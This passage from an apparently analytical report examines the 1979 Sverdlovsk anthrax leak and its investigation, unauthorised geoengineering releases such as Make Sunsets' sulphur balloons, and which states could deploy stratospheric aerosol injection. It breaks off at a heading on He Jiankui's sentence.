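Wampler and Blanton's collection of declassified documents shows how slowly US intelligence became confident. In October 1979 the CIA had a Soviet émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths after an accident, but judged the evidence insufficient to blame an illegal weapons store. In January 1980 *Posev*, a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt, published an anonymous report that correctly named the city and the month. The report described an explosion at a military facility and put the deaths at about a thousand. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found evidence of roadblocks, decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

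In mid-March 1980, American diplomats in Moscow asked the Soviet government what had caused the outbreak. White House officials leaked the accusation before the answer came, and Meselson noted that some people thought the leak had ruined any chance of settling the matter privately. The Soviet government blamed a natural outbreak among livestock and the illegal sale of infected meat. On 24 March the state news agency TASS published "A Germ of Lying", which accused Washington of trying to stir up an arms race.

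US analysts rejected the Soviet explanation but kept part of it. People had kept dying for nearly two months, so the analysts concluded that some victims had inhaled spores and that others had later eaten meat from animals the leak had infected. They also thought the Soviet government had relied almost entirely on the military to handle the outbreak. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated that as much as 10 kg of spores had escaped.

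The analysts were right that the spores came from Compound 19, but wrong about the meat and the military's role, and probably about the amount. These mistakes gave careful readers good reason to doubt the whole American case.

### Why able scientists found the meat story plausible

In 1980 the CIA asked Meselson, who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, to examine the evidence. Textbooks said that people who inhaled anthrax fell ill within about a week. If so, a cloud that passed in hours could hardly explain six weeks of new cases, but infected meat kept in refrigerators could. Researchers in the 1950s had seen much longer delays in monkeys, in some cases about 90 days, but this work did not receive due weight until later.

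Meselson also looked up the villages where livestock had died and noticed that four of them lay in a straight line. The line followed the wind, but he thought there might be a main road there. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) list unusual geography and false official information among the recurring signs of outbreaks that began in laboratories (*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*). They offer these signs as a reason to investigate, not as proof, and in 1980 investigation was impossible because Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners.

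Another misleading clue came from Donald Ellis, an American physicist who had worked in the city from mid-April to mid-May 1979 and noticed nothing unusual. But the outbreak was mostly confined to one district, and he arrived after most of the patients had fallen ill.

Meselson had reason to distrust the intelligence agencies too. In the early 1980s the US government accused Soviet allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin known as "yellow rain". Meselson and other investigators found that the evidence did not support the charge. He may have expected the Sverdlovsk accusation to fail in the same way.

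His attempts to visit Sverdlovsk failed for years. One plan collapsed in 1983 after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. In August 1986 he met four Soviet physicians in Moscow who had dealt with the outbreak. The Nobel-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who also made a fact-finding trip to Moscow that year, wrote that the Soviet account was "very likely to be true".

In April 1988 three Soviet health officials presented the meat story to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They said a plant near Sverdlovsk had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal, which went on sale as animal feed on 25 March 1979. They said private owners had then slaughtered the sick animals and sold the meat. The officials reported 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths, all from the intestinal form.

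Soviet officials even explained why only one child had fallen ill. They said meat was scarce, so families saved it for the adults who did the heaviest work, and schools served only inspected meat. Meselson's study later found no victims under 24, which the leak still does not explain.

The officials also showed autopsy photographs, including striking ones of damaged intestines. A pathologist who worked with Meselson in 1992 said that the pictures available until then had shown only the intestinal damage, not the damage in the chest. The American audience therefore saw a misleading selection of real injuries.

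Meselson wrote that September that the Soviet account was "plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and he called on the next US administration to review its own version. He now says he was only reporting what the physicians had told him and had no strong belief either way. But he went further in the article, writing that more Soviet openness might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

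Meselson and Lederberg knew far more biology than most of the officials they disagreed with. But they were judging evidence the Soviet government had chosen, and a wrong figure in the textbooks made a leak look unlikely. Romanenko had needed only the ordinary case records, which the KGB then took away. Meselson did insist throughout that someone had to go to Sverdlovsk and look.

### Yeltsin's statement

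By 1990 Soviet newspapers were printing interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. Officers at the military laboratory replied that they had been developing a vaccine in 1979 and knew of no leak.

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. In February 1992 he privately told President Bush that the American accusation was correct. On 27 May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". He told the interviewer that he had kept quiet for so long because nobody had asked him.

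The Americans who had welcomed the Soviet officials in 1988 now had to consider whether their guests had lied. Steinbruner (1992) wrote to Lederberg that it mattered whether the KGB had specifically told Yeltsin that the disease had spread through the air. If it had not, the 1988 account might have been incomplete rather than deliberately false.

Yeltsin's statement was strong evidence but not proof. He released no documents, and the head of his committee on biological and chemical disarmament publicly doubted that the infection had come from the base. Scientists who had distrusted the Soviet denials could not simply take Yeltsin's word either.

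### Rebuilding the missing records

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health had at first discouraged the trip, saying there was no point in disturbing "skeletons in the closet", but a local university invited the team. Residents welcomed the visitors, but officials became less helpful as the first visit went on. The officials cancelled meetings and forcibly kept the team out of a district where animals had reportedly died. The commander of Compound 19 said Moscow had not given him permission to talk.

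The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the researchers had to find substitutes. The most important was a list of the dead that the government had compiled from KGB files to compensate their families. Larisa Mishustina, a member of the Russian parliament, gave the researchers a copy.

| Source | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Compensation list | 68 people who died, with birth years and home addresses |
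| Interviews | Relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and 9 survivors or their relatives |
| Graves | 61 markers with names from the list, and 5 with missing or illegible names |
| Autopsy notes | 42 people, all but one of them on the list |
| Hospital lists | About 110 patients screened for anthrax, 48 of whom had died |
| Clinical histories | 5 survivors |

The KGB list is unlikely to have left out victims with inconvenient addresses, since it included 46 of the 48 deaths in the hospital records. The KGB also had no motive to invent victims whose addresses pointed towards a Soviet military base.

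The researchers removed three names because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and they added an unidentified man from the autopsy notes. This left 66 deaths, and 11 survivors brought the total to 77 patients.

Jeanne Guillemin, the sociologist who led the interviews, asked where each person had worked and spent time before falling ill. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients (coincidentally, 66 was also the number who died). They mapped where each of them had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven fell within a narrow zone that ran about 4 km south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the zone, so the team placed them at their homes instead, which brought the total to 60. That choice favoured the team's conclusion, but even without it, 86% of the mapped patients were in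 the zone. Of the six who neither lived nor worked there, three had jobs that might have taken them through it, such as driving a truck.

Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther south along the same line. The most distant, Abramovo, 50 km from the base, lost seven sheep and a cow. Some of the documents on animal deaths came from Pyotr Burgasov, the former deputy health minister who had led the 1988 delegation.

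The leak can be dated from the movements of five victims who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, the base next to Compound 19. A diary showed that the classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. They must therefore have inhaled the spores in the daytime, on or after that Monday. The first patients fell ill on 4 April, so the leak happened no later than that day.

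The researchers then checked wind reports from the city's airport. Between those two dates, the wind blew along the line of cases only on 2 April, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the reports showed a wind from that direction.

### Why the source could not have been meat

People take meat home and share it with their families, so victims of infected meat should have clustered around markets and households. But about 20 of the mapped patients lived outside the narrow zone and had entered it only for work or reserve classes. Soviet officials said that a ceramics factory where 18 of the patients worked had sold infected meat to its staff, but this could not explain why reservists, people in a neighbourhood closer to the base, and sheep also fell ill.

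The human cases lay on the same line as the affected villages, one end of the line was at the laboratory, and the wind had blown along it for one day at the right time. The villages alone would have been weak evidence, because contaminated feed delivered along a road could have produced the same pattern. The timing also counted against meat as the source. The first human case came on 4 April, and the first animal death with a documented diagnosis was on 5 April. If people had caught the disease from sick livestock, the animals should have fallen ill well before them. Other documents mention animal losses from 28 March, but the team found no record of a diagnosis for those.

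The autopsies provided separate evidence, because two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue from 42 victims. In *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993), Meselson explained that all 42 had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, which drain the lungs, but only nine had bleeding in the nodes around the gut. Thirty-nine also had damaged intestines, because the infection had spread through the blood. The photographs from 1988 had shown this late effect, which the audience mistook for the starting point of the disease.

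The Russian military did not accept the result. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior officer in the defence ministry's biological directorate, said that nobody on the base had fallen ill and that a factory had burned infected cows, whose spores might have escaped through the chimney. But the compensation list includes five residents of Compound 19. According to local hearsay, the cows were burned at the ceramics factory, which is south of both bases, so the north wind would have blown the smoke away from them.

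### What remains unproved

Meselson and colleagues said they did not know what work the laboratory had been doing or why the spores escaped. The usual explanation is that staff failed to replace a safety filter. A retired counterintelligence officer said in a 1992 documentary that the KGB had learned this from telephone calls at the laboratory. According to Scientific American, a day crew had removed filters for a check, and the night crew never got the message and started the equipment without the filters.

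The filter story is plausible, and much more likely than the explosion described in early press reports, but it comes from people's recollections, not an open investigation. Its night-shift timing is also hard to reconcile with the reservists, who were at the base only during the day. Meselson said in his interview that he did not know whether the story was true.

The amount released is still disputed. Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, thousands of times less than the DIA's estimate of 10 kg. William Patrick, a veteran of the former American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the low figure. The amount matters because the BWC allows defensive research, which might need only a small quantity, whereas kilograms would have pointed to weapons production. The 1994 study therefore proved a leak from a military laboratory, but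 not a breach of the treaty. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported at the time only that the study raised the possibility of a breach. Much stronger evidence of a breach came from Yeltsin and former weapons scientists.

The full toll is also unknown. The lists agree with the graves, which suggests that not many more than 66 people died and makes the early reports of a thousand deaths very doubtful. But the team interviewed no one inside Compound 19. Survivors are harder to count. Soviet officials reported 32, but the study could document only 11.

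For *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016), Sahl, Pearson and colleagues recovered the bacterium's DNA from two victims' preserved tissue. They found a natural strain with no sign of the genetic engineering or drug resistance that some Western analysts had feared. Standard antibiotics should therefore have worked if patients had received them early enough. The finding does not show where the outbreak began, because a laboratory can grow a natural strain. Yevstigneyev had also argued that victims carried four different strains, too many for a single leak. Sahl and colleagues found no mixture of strains in their two samples, but they did not test the other victims.

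### An accident in place of an inspection

The military has never let a foreigner into Compound 19. Western intelligence had suspected the site for years. Meselson believes that the CIA showed him a satellite photograph of it in 1963, but neither he nor the agency knew what went on inside. The deaths in 1979 gave outsiders evidence they could investigate, including dated graves and witnesses whom the military did not fully control.

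Exposing a leak like this depends heavily on luck. If the wind had blown towards the city centre, far more people might have died, and if it had blown over empty country, foreigners might never have heard of the leak. The evidence became public only because two pathologists had kept their samples and the Soviet state had collapsed.

Official declarations did little to expose the leak. In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information about certain laboratories. In 1987 the Soviet government listed the Sverdlovsk facility but stated that it held no pathogens. Meselson recalls that a Soviet diplomat had to ask him for the facility's coordinates because the defence ministry would not give them to the foreign ministry.

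The Soviet state faced few consequences for the leak. The Reagan administration repeated the accusation for years as part of a wider case against Moscow. The invasion of Afghanistan had already damaged relations. State Department lawyers studied how to charge the Soviet Union with breaking the treaty, but the United States never lodged a formal complaint. The Soviet government stopped producing anthrax at Sverdlovsk, then set up a replacement factory at Stepnogorsk. Its weapons program continued for another 13 years. The only prosecution the Soviet press reported was of two people who had slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat.

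## Geoengineering releases without permission, and the limits set by cost

The people who have put iron in the sea or sulphur in the sky without permission needed only a ship or a camper van, whereas hiding the Soviet weapons program took a police state and about 65,000 staff. One company sells credits for its launches online. None of these releases has measurably changed the climate, because that would take far more material than the people responsible could afford to release.

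### The iron release off Haida Gwaii

In July 2012 Russ George, an American businessman, released 100 tons of iron sulphate into the Pacific from a ship off British Columbia to try to set off a plankton bloom. Skibba's *How One Company Wants to Make Geoengineering Profitable* calls it the largest known geoengineering experiment until then. George had earlier run Planktos, the company whose plans prompted the 2008 rules against commercial ocean fertilisation.

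The money came from Old Massett, a Haida village of fewer than a thousand people on the islands of Haida Gwaii. The villagers voted to put about C$2.5 million into the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation. The company hoped that more plankton would mean more salmon, and that carbon credits would repay the village. The president of the Haida Nation later said the villagers had voted for a salmon project, and would have refused if anyone had told them it might do harm or breach an international agreement. The couples in He Jiankui's experiment were in a similar position, since their consent form described an AIDS vaccine study.

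The Guardian revealed the release in mid-October 2012, about three months after it happened. Critics said it breached the 2010 biodiversity decision and the 2008 resolution under the dumping treaties. Neither text bound a private company directly, but Canadian law requires a permit to dispose of material at sea. The treaty members expressed grave concern that autumn, and Canadian officials searched the company's offices in March 2013. The company denied breaking the law. There is no sign that prosecutors brought charges.

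Satellites recorded an intense bloom covering about 10,000 square kilometres, but the region also has natural blooms, and nobody has established how much carbon sank into deep water. Supporters credited the iron with a large run of pink salmon in 2013. Salmon numbers vary so much from year to year that one good season is very weak evidence.

### Two balloons in Mexico

Ten years later Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, tried the other form of geoengineering. Outside a camper van in Baja California, he released two weather balloons, each carrying less than 10 grams of sulphur dioxide. He told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jakarta Post, that he did not know what had happened to them.

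Sources disagree about when he did this. Daly, Mastroleo and Carabajal (2025), in *“Make Sunsets” in Mexico*, give April 2023, but that cannot be right, because the Mexican government had already responded by then. Miller, in *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*, gives April 2022. This fits a newsletter of 31 December that year, in which Iseman's company, Make Sunsets (2022), complained that MIT Technology Review had been going to write about it with or without its comments. The release therefore went undetected for about eight months, and it came to light because a journalist took an interest.

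In January 2023 Mexico's government announced that it would ban solar geoengineering, including stratospheric aerosol injection and other ways of reflecting sunlight. *Startup halts geoengineering operation in Mexico* (Hiar, 2023) reported that the company, Make Sunsets, said on 18 January that it would stop operating there. By March, Mexican officials were drafting a national standard and planning to enlist other countries. One senior official asked why an American company had come to Mexico instead of experimenting at home. Luke Iseman, the company's co-founder, replied that particles released near the tropics stay up longer, and that he already had a truck and camper in Baja.

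Mexico's ban itself is hard to find. Two years later, *US Environmental Protection Agency Shines Spotlight on “Make Sunsets”*, from the solar geoengineering website SRM360, reported that no further details had emerged. In April 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated that Mexico had already banned Make Sunsets, then had to correct itself, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*.

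David Keith, a physicist who has spent much of his career on solar geoengineering, called the launch a "stunt" but thought a ban would be unenforceable, because every commercial flight puts sulphur into the stratosphere. A law could avoid this problem by distinguishing releases by their purpose, as American reporting rules already do. But a Mexican ban would not prevent a launch from a neighbouring country, which would affect Mexico's climate just as much.

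### Launches in the United States

Less than five weeks after announcing its withdrawal from Mexico, the company reported three launches near Reno, Nevada. A 1972 law requires anyone planning to modify the weather to tell the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) at least ten days in advance, and the regulations extend this to releases meant to alter incoming sunlight. NOAA said Make Sunsets had not notified it of the launches. Iseman had sought clearance from the aviation authorities without mentioning the sulphur dioxide, and said he knew of no rule requiring him to mention it.

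The company later began filing reports, and one covering May 2023 to early January 2024 is on NOAA's website. Filing brought the company into compliance with the law but did not restrict its activities, because NOAA records such activities and has no power to refuse them. In March 2024 the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder and others petitioned NOAA to ask for more information and to plan for real regulation, but a year later he had heard of no result.

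On 15 April 2025 the EPA (2025) demanded information from the company under the Clean Air Act and gave it 30 days to answer. The agency said it did not know where the company launched its balloons or where it got the gas. Tracy Hester, who teaches environmental law at the University of Houston, told SRM360 that the act "doesn't squarely apply" and offers no clear way to regulate the launches. The company replied with help from two former EPA lawyers, Green Prophet reported, and launched five more balloons the same month.

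By July 2025 EPA had still not decided whether it could stop the releases. Its *Government Action* page put the company's total at about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide, which it called "extraordinarily low". The page said that EPA was reviewing its powers in case the activity grew, and that Congress might need to create new powers or another agency might need to take over.

The launches continued. Poulin dates one to February 2026 in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, a 2026 guide from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. SRM360's *Make Sunsets* page lists the project as ongoing, with more than 160 balloons launched and 140 kg of sulphur dioxide released since February 2023. There is no public record of a fine or an order to stop.

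Money may be a bigger threat to the company than regulators. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that it had 13 months of cash left. But it had only 16 months' worth in December 2022, when it was spending about $40,000 a month, and by April 2024 it had raised a little over $1.2 million from venture capital firms (Michigan Public, 2024). Keeping a small, defiant launch program going for four years has therefore cost relatively little.

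State legislatures have been more active than Congress. By April 2025, lawmakers in 31 states had introduced bills against solar geoengineering, but only Tennessee had adopted a ban. Florida and Louisiana followed later that year. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) describes further bills in 2026, many covering outdoor research as well as deployment. Make Sunsets launches from California and Nevada, so the three bans did not apply to it.

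A British release attracted much less attention. In September 2022 the independent researcher Andrew Lockley and his collaborators launched a balloon in England that released a few hundred grams of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, many times more than the two Mexican balloons carried. They called it an equipment test. MIT Technology Review revealed it the following March. There may have been other releases, since Michigan Public noted that some projects keep their work secret.

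### The founders' defence

Iseman's best argument is that his releases are small. In April 2025 he told SRM360 that his largest balloon had carried 3.1 kg of sulphur dioxide, and told Inside Climate News that the largest held under 2 kg. Both figures are below the 6 kg that he said an airliner emits between San Francisco and New York. He also pointed out that the EPA had relaxed emission rules for coal plants the same week it pursued his two-person company.

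People who do not share his aims agreed with him about this. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist at Cornell University, said that some American coal plants emit over 20 tons of sulphate a day. At that rate, a plant emits as much in about ten minutes as Make Sunsets has released in total in the United States. Bookbinder said that a hundred years of launches would release less than an industrial facility emits in two days.

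If 140 kg of sulphur dioxide cooled the planet in proportion to Mount Pinatubo's 20 million tons, the temperature would fall by about two billionths of a degree, which is too little to measure. The balloons are very unlikely to have harmed anyone's health or changed anyone's weather.

The legal defence is also fairly strong, because the biodiversity decision is not binding and the United States never ratified the convention behind it. The company's clearest lapse was failing to report the first Nevada launches. Whether Iseman is a rogue actor is debatable, because governments and scientists had never clearly agreed that nobody should release a few grams. They had come much closer to agreeing that nobody should deploy geoengineering for profit without oversight, which the company says it wants to do.

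Iseman also argues that the proper authorities have failed. "If the 'responsible experts' were solving the problem, we wouldn't have to," he wrote to Reuters. He said he would welcome clearer regulation but that governments were moving too slowly. His impatience is understandable, since the United Nations now accepts that limiting warming to 1.5°C is out of reach, as Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports.

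But the argument about scale weakens the case for the product. Freethink's *The startup using balloons to cool the planet*, a sympathetic account, explains that a $10 credit pays for one gram of sulphur dioxide, which the company says offsets the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide for a year. Carbon dioxide stays in the air far longer, so a customer would have to keep buying credits for generations. By April 2025 the company had sold 128,000 credits. Even if its formula is right, those credits offset the warming from only about 3% of one coal plant's annual emissions for one year.

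The launches have not produced much knowledge either. Daly and colleagues point out that they have no scientific purpose and amount to a tiny deployment. A supporter could say that the launches have at least started a debate, and Visioni welcomed the increase in public discussion. That does not answer Mexico's complaint that nobody had asked its permission.

### Harm to sanctioned research

The political damage was clearest in Mexico, where the government proposed to ban all solar geoengineering experiments, including those by scientists who had nothing to do with Make Sunsets. Daly and colleagues found that missing governance made up 16% of the risks mentioned in Latin American and Caribbean media coverage of the affair, while health made up only 1%. They worry that the public will lose trust in legitimate research, and that bans will treat scientific experiments and commercial releases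 alike.

The company is harder to blame outside Mexico. The best-known research project, Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, began in 2015 and was meant to release a little chalk dust from a balloon. Keith helped lead it. In 2021, a year before Iseman launched anything, Sweden halted a planned test flight after objections from the indigenous Saami people. Harvard gave up the project in 2024.

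In early 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. The city council learned of the experiment from The New York Times and voted unanimously to stop it. The equipment had run for a total of 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *Canceled Experiment to Block the Sun Won't Stop Rich Donors from Trying*. The researchers had caused the conflict by not telling the city about the experiment. The state bans on geoengineering also have other causes, including an old conspiracy theory about aircraft trails.

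Funding for geoengineering research has grown despite the rogue releases. In 2025 a British government agency committed £57 million to the field, including money for a few small outdoor experiments. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik. The fear that rogue releases would discredit the whole field has so far proved exaggerated, though they may have made research harder in Mexico.

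Review of geoengineering experiments has had the perverse effect of directing nearly all the public opposition at the researchers most willing to be careful. The Harvard team spent nine years seeking approval and released nothing, while Iseman released sulphur at his first attempt without asking anyone in Mexico for permission.

### What it would take to cool the planet

In his free-driver model, Weitzman assumed that cooling the planet is so cheap that a country can treat it as free. If that were also true for individuals, Iseman's successors could be dangerous. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) tested this idea by examining what one demanding deployment would require. It would cover the whole planet, continue without interruption, and make the world 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be.

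Such a deployment would need between 1 million and 10 million tons of sulphur a year. Sulphur makes up half the weight of sulphur dioxide, so even the lower figure means 2 million tons of the gas a year, about 14 million times what Make Sunsets released in three years. To release that much, the company would have to launch about 1.8 million of its largest balloons a day. At $10 a gram, this would cost its customers $20 trillion a year.

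Horton and colleagues therefore expect any serious deployment to use aircraft. The planes would have to carry heavy loads into the lower stratosphere in the tropics and subtropics, where the stratosphere begins higher than it does elsewhere. No existing aircraft can do this. The fleet would have from just under a hundred to several hundred planes, with more than twice as many engines, and the direct cost would be tens of billions of dollars a year.

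Only a few companies can design such planes and engines. Their home governments are among their most important customers and treat them as strategic assets, so Horton and colleagues argue that none, even if privately owned, would take on the work against its government's wishes. This would stop a billionaire who could afford it. That leaves ten countries with the technical ability: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

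The planes would also need secure airbases at low latitudes in both hemispheres. Six of the ten countries have access to such bases, and India may be close enough to the equator to manage. Germany, Japan and Canada lack access but could probably negotiate it, so the need for bases rules out far fewer countries than the need for aircraft does.

A state that deployed would also face opposition from other states, and Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China have enough economic, diplomatic and military power to carry on against strong resistance. Their example is India, whose large drug industry depends on Chinese ingredients and whose armed forces depend on Russian parts. If Washington and Beijing both objected to an Indian deployment, they could make it too damaging for India to continue. Horton and colleagues do not think anyone can predict whether the United States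 and China could stop each other.

If they are right, the unilateralist's curse is weaker here. In the earlier example, ten well-meaning actors with independent errors carried out a harmful act 82% of the time, but two such actors would do so only 29% of the time. That is still a high chance of a planetary mistake, and real governments do not act only for the good of everyone.

### Whether two countries could really stop the rest

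Horton and colleagues support their argument with three Cold War cases. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted scientific research in Antarctica and an end to nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The research went ahead, and the tests eventually stopped. The two countries disagreed about Project West Ford, an American plan to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet government threatened to destroy the needles, but the United States launched them anyway in 1963, and satellites soon made the technology obsolete.

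The nuclear case is weaker support than it appears. The superpowers and Britain signed their test ban in 1963, but France did not announce that it would stop atmospheric testing until 1974, and China continued until 1980. The two superpowers therefore needed 11 and 17 years to change the behaviour of two weaker countries, and they apparently had to offer something in return, since American technical help with underground testing probably mattered in both cases. A geoengineering deployment that cooled the world by half a degree per decade would lower temperatures by more than half a degree in 11 years.

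The comparison is imperfect because France and China thought nuclear weapons vital to their survival, and a government might give up a cooling program more easily. But a country losing many people to heat might not. In 2026, heat waves led India's official policy institute, NITI Aayog, to set up a working group on the risks and governance of solar geoengineering, according to the newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026). This is a long way from deployment, but it shows why more countries may become interested.

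The argument also assumes that the United States and China will care about stratospheric aerosol injection, though neither has an official position on it. Horton and colleagues accept that the other eight countries would have much more freedom if neither power felt strongly about it. They also assume that the two powers will remain far ahead of everyone else until at least mid-century.

### A smaller, slower or interrupted deployment

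Horton and colleagues call their scenario extreme and do not recommend it. They chose it because some influential people discuss something similar. A lone actor could attempt something less ambitious, so each condition in the scenario should be tested separately.

If the amount of sulphur needed falls in proportion, cooling the world by 0.1°C would take a tenth as much as cooling it by 1°C, and perhaps ten to several dozen aircraft. Horton and colleagues think all ten countries could certainly begin a deployment that measurably affected the whole planet but stayed small enough for its backers to deny harming anyone. Such a deployment might not alarm the superpowers, in which case more countries might be able to start one. Horton and colleagues suggest that the ability to start may matter most in politics, because governments' attitudes are likely to change once a program exists.

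A less urgent program would cost less per year. Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?* describes an earlier study of a program that would begin 15 years in the future. The researchers consulted aerospace companies and estimated an average cost of $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year over the first 15 years. Many governments and the richest individuals could afford that. They would still need somebody to build a new aircraft, so the political obstacle would remain even if money were mostly no longer a problem.

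How hard it is to get suitable aircraft depends on where the particles are released. The stratosphere begins lower near the poles, where planes could release particles at 12 to 13 km, according to Ocean Visions' *State of Approach*. Airliners already fly almost that high, so modified versions of existing planes might work. Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) describes such a scheme to cool each pole during its summer. Its designer, Wake Smith, estimated the extra cost of expanding and building airports at about $15 billion, which he thought only the largest economies could pay. Releasing particles near the poles also cools the whole planet less efficiently. But it doesn't require an entirely new aircraft, which removes much of the argument that only ten countries could take part.

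The hardest part for a lone actor would be keeping the program going, because it would have to keep replacing the particles through elections, recessions and wars. CleanTechnica (2026) says a large program would have to continue for a century or more. If it stopped, rapid warming would follow, which scientists call termination shock. This should deter any government that thinks ahead, but it would not prevent a reckless one from starting.

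The danger of stopping also depends on how much warming the particles are offsetting. Ending a program that had cooled the world by 0.1°C would bring back only 0.1°C of warming, so other countries could shut it down without causing a disaster. They might have to let a large program continue. The best time to stop an unwanted deployment is therefore early, but that is also when it looks least threatening and governments have the least reason to act.

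Opponents might also be able to partly cancel the cooling. Solar Geoengineering Updates describes simulations in which coarse calcite particles cleared enough aerosol from the stratosphere to offset about 30% of the effect. Weitzman's assumption that others could not easily reverse a free driver's choice still mostly holds. The laboratory groups that could cancel one another's contributions did worse than those that could not, so a counter-measure might make matters worse even if it worked.

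### Stardust and the researchers' forecast

More than half of the researchers in a New Scientist survey, featured in the October issue of Solar Geoengineering Updates (2025), expected a rogue deployment. This finding conflicts less with Horton and colleagues than it seems to, because the two partly address different questions. A rogue can be a state, and an attempt need not be large or successful. Releasing a few thousand tons for a year would count as a rogue deployment without controlling the climate. Climate researchers may also have no special knowledge of how aircraft makers or foreign ministries behave.

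Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American firm founded in 2023, has done more than any other company to make a private deployment look possible. It had raised $15 million by April 2024 and announced another $60 million in October 2025. Poulin reports that it employed 25 scientists and engineers and that nobody outside the company could say whether it had run outdoor tests. Its critics objected more to its secrecy than to the quality of its staff.

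Stardust disclosed much more in May 2026, when it published papers on its particles. They are made of amorphous silica, a common food additive, and are half a thousandth of a millimetre across. The company would release them at about 18 km and says that they are safe, biodegradable and could reflect up to 1% of incoming sunlight. One paper proposes marking particles so that monitors could trace them to their source, and describes deployment as premature. These are useful steps, but the safety claims come from a company that hopes to sell the product, and solid particles have had much less study than sulphates, whose effects have been observed after many volcanic eruptions.

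There is no evidence that Stardust has released anything without permission, so it is not a rogue actor in the sense used here. It also does not seem to want to act alone, since Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that it wants governments as customers. All its funding would pay for less than two weeks of even the slower program that Physics World describes, and its particles would still need high-altitude aircraft.

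It matters because it could change what governments are able and willing to do. A country without its own research program could buy a finished method, though it would still have to find planes. Horton and colleagues treat companies as followers of their governments, which is probably right about aircraft manufacturers. But investors who have put $75 million into a product that only governments can use have a strong reason to persuade one to use it. Horton and colleagues leave out this kind of influence because they focus on who could deploy without much help.

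### Whether anyone could do it in secret

A cooling program would be much harder to hide than a weapons laboratory. *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs* (Smith, Alberola and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one country could alter another's climate without its knowledge, and concludes that secrecy is plausible only at very small scales. Other countries would probably notice a larger program before it began, by tracking the unusual aircraft it needed, and satellites could then follow the plumes. Reflective, an organisation that plans research in this field, also thinks a deployment large enough to affect the climate is unlikely to escape notice, but it wants scientists to model in advance what different kinds of injection would look like.

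Dual-use work would be harder to disguise here than it was in the Soviet Union, because there are few innocent explanations for a hundred heavy aircraft flying repeatedly into the stratosphere. Modified airliners near the poles might be easier to explain for a while. Early warning would be valuable because, according to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), cooling could begin within months of a large deployment.

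Wake Smith co-wrote the study of the ten countries, the earlier cost estimate and the work on detection, and designed the polar scheme, so these reassuring findings are not entirely independent. His expertise in aviation is a good reason to take them seriously, but an error in his assumptions about aircraft would affect them all. Horton and colleagues acknowledge that an unforeseen way of lifting material could put deployment within reach of others.

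For now, cost restrains geoengineers much more than it restrained He Jiankui. He needed to edit only a few embryos to break his field's norm, and each child bore the full risk. A balloon company can break the norm against unauthorized releases just as cheaply, but the harm grows with the tonnage released, and large releases require a fleet. The weakest-link problem is therefore less severe in the stratosphere than the low price of a launch suggests. It remains serious among the few states that could build a fleet. If the United States or China decided to deploy one, other countries would probably know in advance but be unable to stop it.

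## Whether punishment and new rules deterred the next actor

Cost would do little to stop another He Jiankui, so governments had to rely mainly on punishing him and tightening their rules. Nobody has confirmed the birth of another gene-edited baby since the three children in his trial. This is consistent with the punishment having worked, but it could have other explanations. A child's death in Shanghai in 2025 exposed weaknesses that China's reforms had not fixed.

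### He Jiankui's sentence and his return to research

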